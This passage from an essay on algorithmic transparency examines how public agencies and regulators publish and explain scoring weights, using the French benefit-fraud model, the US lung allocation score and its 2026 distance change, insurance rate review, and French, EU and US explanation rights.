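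The legal dispute was about whether the profiling was lawful, not about the weight or the error. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system from the start of 2021 because it found no sufficient legal basis for this kind of profiling. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back to establish how far the score would determine what caseworkers did. The same question is in dispute in France.

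### Which disputes the weights could settle

Publication settled what each country's formula contains. The AMS model subtracted points for women, and CNAF's formula raises the scores of people who receive in-work benefits. Publishing the French weights also revealed the email variable, which a table of group averages would not have shown.

Settling the remaining disputes requires more data. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* (2026) reports La Quadrature du Net's complaint that CNAF has kept its training data secret. With those data, outsiders could refit the model, test the odds ratios that rest on few files, and see what happens when they add sex or nationality. To learn whom inspectors actually visit, they would also need records of checks, broken down by group and score, with the result of each check.

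CNAF plans to collect much of this. It intends to measure how often it checks different groups, including by sex, nationality and disability, and how many high-scoring files inspectors choose not to check. It will also compare the model's results with those of random selection and of checking the households that receive the most money. The agency has promised to share the indicators on groups and on inspectors' choices with its ethics committee, but its note contains no commitment to publish them.

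## Who sets the weights and what explanation the law requires

In France and Austria, outsiders could argue about the weights only after an agency had chosen them. The US transplant network invited debate before choosing the weights in its new score for allocating donor lungs. It recorded who wanted which weight, what the responsible committee decided and why, and how its board later changed the result.

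### The lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for offering donated organs in the United States. Until March 2023 it sorted lung candidates into 36 classes by features such as distance and blood type, and ranked people by medical need only within a class. As Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, explain, a much sicker patient 251 nautical miles from the donor hospital could not pass someone at 249 miles, because the first zone ended at 250. The new score is a sum of up to 100 points:

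| Component | Maximum in 2023 | Maximum since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year without a transplant (less survival, more points) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when registered | 20 | 18.89 |
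| Donated an organ in the past | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

These maximums are the weights. A formula first converts each component to a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight multiplies the result. For survival without a transplant, the conversion is

$$\frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}$$

where $d$ is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year. A patient with 276 days gets 0.05 and one with 97 days gets 0.40, so the score is linear in the converted values but not in days.

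The two survival components have equal weights but affect candidates' rankings differently. OPTN's *Summary of CAS subscores used for allocation in active lung registrations* (2026) gives the points of about 1,000 candidates in January 2026, when each component was still worth up to 25. For survival without a transplant, half the candidates had 0.35 points or fewer and 95 percent had 3.6 or fewer, but the top 1 percent had more than 14. For survival after a transplant, the middle half of candidates had between 18.5 and 20.1 points. The component for survival without a transplant barely separates most candidates, but it can raise a few very sick people far above the rest.

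### How the committee chose the weights

OPTN's lung committee began by estimating the weights that the old system implied. For adult donors, that system ranked people roughly as if closeness had a weight of 81 percent and medical priority 10 percent. The 81 percent resulted from sorting people by distance first, not from anyone choosing that weight.

The committee then asked the public, in an exercise that 196 people completed in 2020. Participants compared the components in pairs and judged how much more important one was than the other. If someone considers survival twice as important as blood type and four times as important as height, and blood type twice as important as height, then weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or about 57, 29 and 14 percent, fit all three answers. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method looks for weights that fit them approximately.

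Participants favored children, survival and patients who are hard to match. They gave efficient placement about 10 percent of the weight, although people who worked for organ procurement organizations ranked it higher. The participants were 196 volunteers, so the averages depend a good deal on who took part.

Simulations tested ten sets of weights in two rounds. In the second round, giving 25 percent each to survival before and after transplant produced the best combined survival. A separate analysis by researchers at MIT found that children's transplant rates changed little once the weight for being a child passed 20 percent. It also found that a weight above 10 percent for blood type could overcompensate, leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with O and B.

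The committee did not always follow the public. Participants wanted a weight of about 12 percent for people who had donated an organ, but the committee set it at 5 percent. It reasoned that such people very rarely need a lung, that any extra weight for them would have to be taken from other factors, and that the survival estimate would already reflect any harm from the donation. The committee measured distance in a straight line because outsiders can check that more easily, although live travel data would predict costs better.

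A simulation can estimate how many people will die under each set of weights, but it can't determine how many points a past donor deserves. Someone who thinks 5 percent is too low at least knows which body chose it and what reasons they need to rebut. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, reports that early results showed more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

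### An emergency change

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported a rise in organs being given to people out of list order. The rise coincided with the introduction of the 2023 score. Distant offers involving many hospitals are harder to arrange, so the board asked the lung committee for ways to simplify the process.

According to the minutes from OPTN (2025), the committee had little time for modeling. It found that deaths on the waiting list rose when the weight on closeness went above 15 percent. All its members were uneasy about changing the score, partly because out-of-order offers were already falling toward their old level. They still voted nine to none, with three abstentions, that 15 percent with a new distance scale was the most responsible choice if the board had to act at once. The board adopted it on November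 20, 2025, by 30 votes to 2.

The new weights took effect on May 7, 2026. The resolution, included in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), requires public comment within the next six months and ends the change after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. A patient group, the Lung Transplant Foundation, objected that the change had skipped the usual comment period and that the committee had opposed it unanimously. The minutes support the first objection, but the second leaves out the conditional vote. Comments closed on July 3, and the agenda OPTN (2026) published for the board's August 20 meeting lists no vote on the lung weights.

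The board voted on the 15 percent in public, so it is clear who is responsible for it. The reasons for it are weaker than those for the 2023 weights. A correlation in time doesn't show that the score caused the out-of-order offers, and those offers declined under the old weights, which counts against there being an emergency.

### A new distance scale

The board multiplied every other weight by 85/90, which preserved the balance among those components and changed only how each compares with distance. For some patients, the effect of distance grew by far more than the 50% that the table suggests, because the board also changed how it converts miles to points.

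Under the old formulas, a patient 400 nautical miles from the donor hospital got 8.4 points for closeness and one at 1,000 miles got 7.2, a difference of about 1.3 before rounding. Under the new one they get 12.75 and 3.75, a difference of 9. Consider two invented patients who match on everything except distance and urgency:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the donor hospital | 1,000 miles | 400 miles |
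| Expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | 97 | 276 |
| Points for urgency and closeness, old rule | 17.2 | 9.7 |
| Points for urgency and closeness, new rule | 13.2 | 13.9 |

Patient A, who is much closer to death, used to come first and now comes second. Neither the new weight nor the new scale alone would have reversed the order. This example uses invented patients, so it can't show how often this happens, but the effect may be worst for people who need a wide search to find a match. A study in the journal *CHEST* found that rules emphasizing distance push patients with hard-to-match features, such as blood type O, further down the list, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy.

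An earlier correction is even harder to see in the weights, because the weight on blood type was 5 percent both before and after it. On OPTN's web page *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha says that transplant rates for type O patients fell after March 2023 and that OPTN raised their points to 5 in September.

### What a change record must hold

A patient who asks in 2027 why someone else got a lung in April 2026 needs the rule as it was in April 2026. For a reviewer to recompute a past decision, the agency has to keep:

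- the weights and intercept, with as many decimals as the software used
- the definition of each feature, including its unit and any formula that converts it to points
- every floor, cap and rounding rule, and the point in the calculation where it applies
- the threshold, or whatever else turned the score into a decision
- a version number, with the dates on which that version started and stopped
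- the inputs as they stood when the agency decided, and any exception or override

OPTN comes close. Its update prints the old and new formulas side by side and dates each version: the original from March 2023, the blood-type correction from September 27, 2023, and the current weights from May 7, 2026. But the policy text gives the first weight as 23.61, while the comment page gives 23.6111, a difference that could matter in a near tie. The comment page also labels the old weights "current", despite a note that changes are already in effect.

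When candidates compete for a lung, there is no fixed threshold, so the reviewer also needs the other candidates' scores for that donor and a record of who declined. For the rent office's loans, the reviewer needs only the cut-off of 1 and the date it applied. An agency can test its own record by giving an outsider a few old files and seeing whether the outsider gets the same results.

A record of this kind should also name the person or body that approved each change and state their reason. Scores can be calculated without this information, but someone who objects to the 5 percent weight for past donors would not know whom to address or what reasoning to challenge.

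### Regulators who read coefficients

Insurance supervisors in US states have long reviewed the formulas that insurers use to set prices. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners published a white paper to guide them, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, which concentrates on generalized linear models, a family that includes ordinary and logistic regression. In a typical pricing model, the expected cost of claims is the exponential of a weighted sum, so each coefficient becomes a multiplier. A coefficient of 0.18 for cars parked on the street, for example, multiplies the expected cost by $e^{0.18}$, or about 1.20.

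The white paper suggests asking for a definition of every variable and a rational explanation of why it should raise or lower claims. Reviewers also ask for the uncertainty around each coefficient, and question coefficients that could easily be due to chance. Asking for the uncertainty would have been useful in France, where CNAF explained an odds ratio of 0.9 that rested on about 240 files.

Supervisors also compare the multipliers the model produces with those the insurer wants to charge. If the model produces 1.20 for street parking and the insurer files 1.10, someone at the company chose the lower number, perhaps to avoid losing customers. A reader needs the price list to calculate the price correctly, and the fitted coefficients to see where the insurer departed from the model.

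Random forests and similar models have no coefficients to review, so later appendices to the white paper call for substitutes, including rankings of the variables by importance, plots of how predictions change with each variable, and settings such as the number of trees. These substitutes are weaker evidence than coefficients. For example, if parking on the street raises predicted claims by 100 dollars in cities and lowers them by 100 dollars elsewhere, a plot of the average effect could be flat.

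Unlike readers of a published formula, state insurance supervisors can demand data and, in many states, block a rate. They can also read material that the insurer doesn't want competitors to see.

### The French duty to give weights as applied

French law gives individuals the most direct right to coefficients. According to the Defender of Rights' *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), the duties in France's administrative code apply whenever an agency uses an algorithm to make or help make an individual decision. A spreadsheet that calculates someone's benefit from fixed criteria counts as an algorithm, so an agency can't avoid these duties by saying its points table isn't artificial intelligence.

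The agency must tell people that it used an algorithm. Under article R. 311-3-1-2 of the code, anyone subject to such a decision can then ask for four things in a form they can understand:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it used and where they came from
- its parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, applied to the person's own situation
- the operations it carried out

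The third item requires more than a list of weights. If the rent office were French, it would have to tell our usual tenant that the grant started at 100 dollars, that two months of arrears added 400 and an eviction notice 150, and that a missing document subtracted 100. The tenant could then check each input against their own papers. For a softmax or logistic rule, the agency would have to give a list of log-odds, which few people can use. Because the answer must be intelligible, this should lead the agency to explain the change in probability as well.

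The right has two practical weaknesses. People have to ask for an explanation, and the Defender of Rights has received few complaints about algorithms, partly because people can't see that one was involved. The law also protects certain secrets, including those that help agencies detect offenses, which is close to CNAF's reason for withholding its code. But France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an agency may not base an individual decision on an algorithm alone if it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret.

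### Why a formula is not enough in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. She wanted to know how the credit agency had assessed her.

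The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible.

It suggested that a what-if answer, which tells the person what change in their data would have changed the result, might be sufficient. Such answers are easy to compute for a linear rule. The rent office could tell the refused tenant, who has been in a part-time job for two years, that nine years in the job would have led to approval with everything else the same. The tenant might learn more from this than from the weight of 0.2.

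What-if answers are a poor substitute for weights in an audit, though. An office could give every applicant a truthful answer without revealing that it penalizes part-time work, by always choosing another feature to vary. Auditors can also learn little from individual answers about averages for men and women. The ruling concerns what one person needs to understand and contest a decision, and does not prevent an agency from publishing its weights too.

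### The EU AI Act's later dates

The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for credit scoring and public benefits. Providers will have to keep technical documentation and design the systems to log events automatically. People will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them.

These high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit and benefits, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

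Many linear policies may fall outside the act. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and software that only applies a committee's points table doesn't infer anything. The European Commission's guidelines of 2025 also place some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition, though the boundary is unclear. The French duty and the data protection right don't depend on that definition.

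### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a US lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons or tell the person that they can request them. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The lender must give the principal reasons, and these must relate to factors it actually scored. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

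The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons but requires neither. Both find the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score. For a linear score, the difference from the average on each factor is the feature's contribution with that average as the baseline, $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$.

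Take the rent office's loan rule and the same refused tenant. With invented averages, the two methods give:

| Feature | Weight | Tenant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 0.2 | 2 | 4.25 | −0.45 | 4.5 | −0.50 |
| Part-time work | −0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.30 | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| Guarantor | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
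| Missed payments | −0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.09 | 0.1 | −0.27 |

Both methods rank years in the job first and part-time work second. If the office gives three reasons, the third is the lack of a guarantor under the first method and the missed payment under the second. Either notice would be acceptable, and the tenant could not know that the office had a choice of method.

A lender can write "length of employment" on the notice without saying whether it was too short, how many points the applicant lost for it, or what would lead to approval.

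The stated reasons can still reveal a problem in the scoring rule. Regulation B forbids lenders to discount income because it comes from part-time work. The rent office doesn't score income, so it's debatable whether its penalty for part-time work violates the regulation. But a tenant who reads "part-time work" on the notice can take that specific reason to a lawyer.

### Gaming

Agencies often argue that people will manipulate a rule once they know it, and there is good evidence that this can happen. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide who could get social benefits. After the government released the formula to local officials, a suspicious number of households began to score just below the eligibility threshold.

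In that case, officials who could influence the data had the formula, so publishing it to applicants might have had a different effect. Researchers could also detect the manipulation from a pattern in the distribution of scores. An agency that publishes its weights should look for the same pattern and check a sample of inputs, particularly near the threshold.

The danger depends on which features the rule uses. Lung patients can't change their blood type, and hospitals can't change their distance from a donor. But doctors have some influence over other inputs to the lung score, such as how much oxygen a patient receives. Some changes are what the office wants, such as when a tenant starts paying on time because missed payments lower their score.

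When a rule really is easy to cheat, one possible compromise is to release only old versions, as CNAF was first required to do. But then people can't check the current rule while it affects them. CNAF later decided to publish its new model, which weakens the claim that an agency must keep its weights secret to target checks.

### Trade secrets

Companies that sell scores have a stronger interest in secrecy than public agencies, which don't compete with anyone to provide benefits. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against that of the person scored. The Court also held that national law cannot exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

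Insurance supervisors can read a model's weights in confidence, which protects the company and still allows an expert check. But the public has to trust the supervisor, and the people with the most direct knowledge of a bad feature definition may never see it. Secrecy also protects companies less than they might think when a linear model returns its scores, because an outsider can recover the weights with a few well-chosen queries.

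### False reassurance

Another objection is that publishing a policy makes it look better examined than it is. The apartment-price experiments give this some support, since people who saw the coefficients were slower to correct an absurd prediction. Every detail of the lung score was public, including the formula for distance, but nobody could have learned from the weights that hospitals and procurement organizations were giving some lungs to people out of order.

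Critics could use the weights to dispute the 2026 change and to calculate its effect on a particular patient. That is a reason to publish more than the formula. OPTN plans to give its lung committee monthly figures on the new rule and detailed reports every three months. The reports may include deaths on the waiting list and the share of lungs that go to people out of order, broken down by blood type, height and region.
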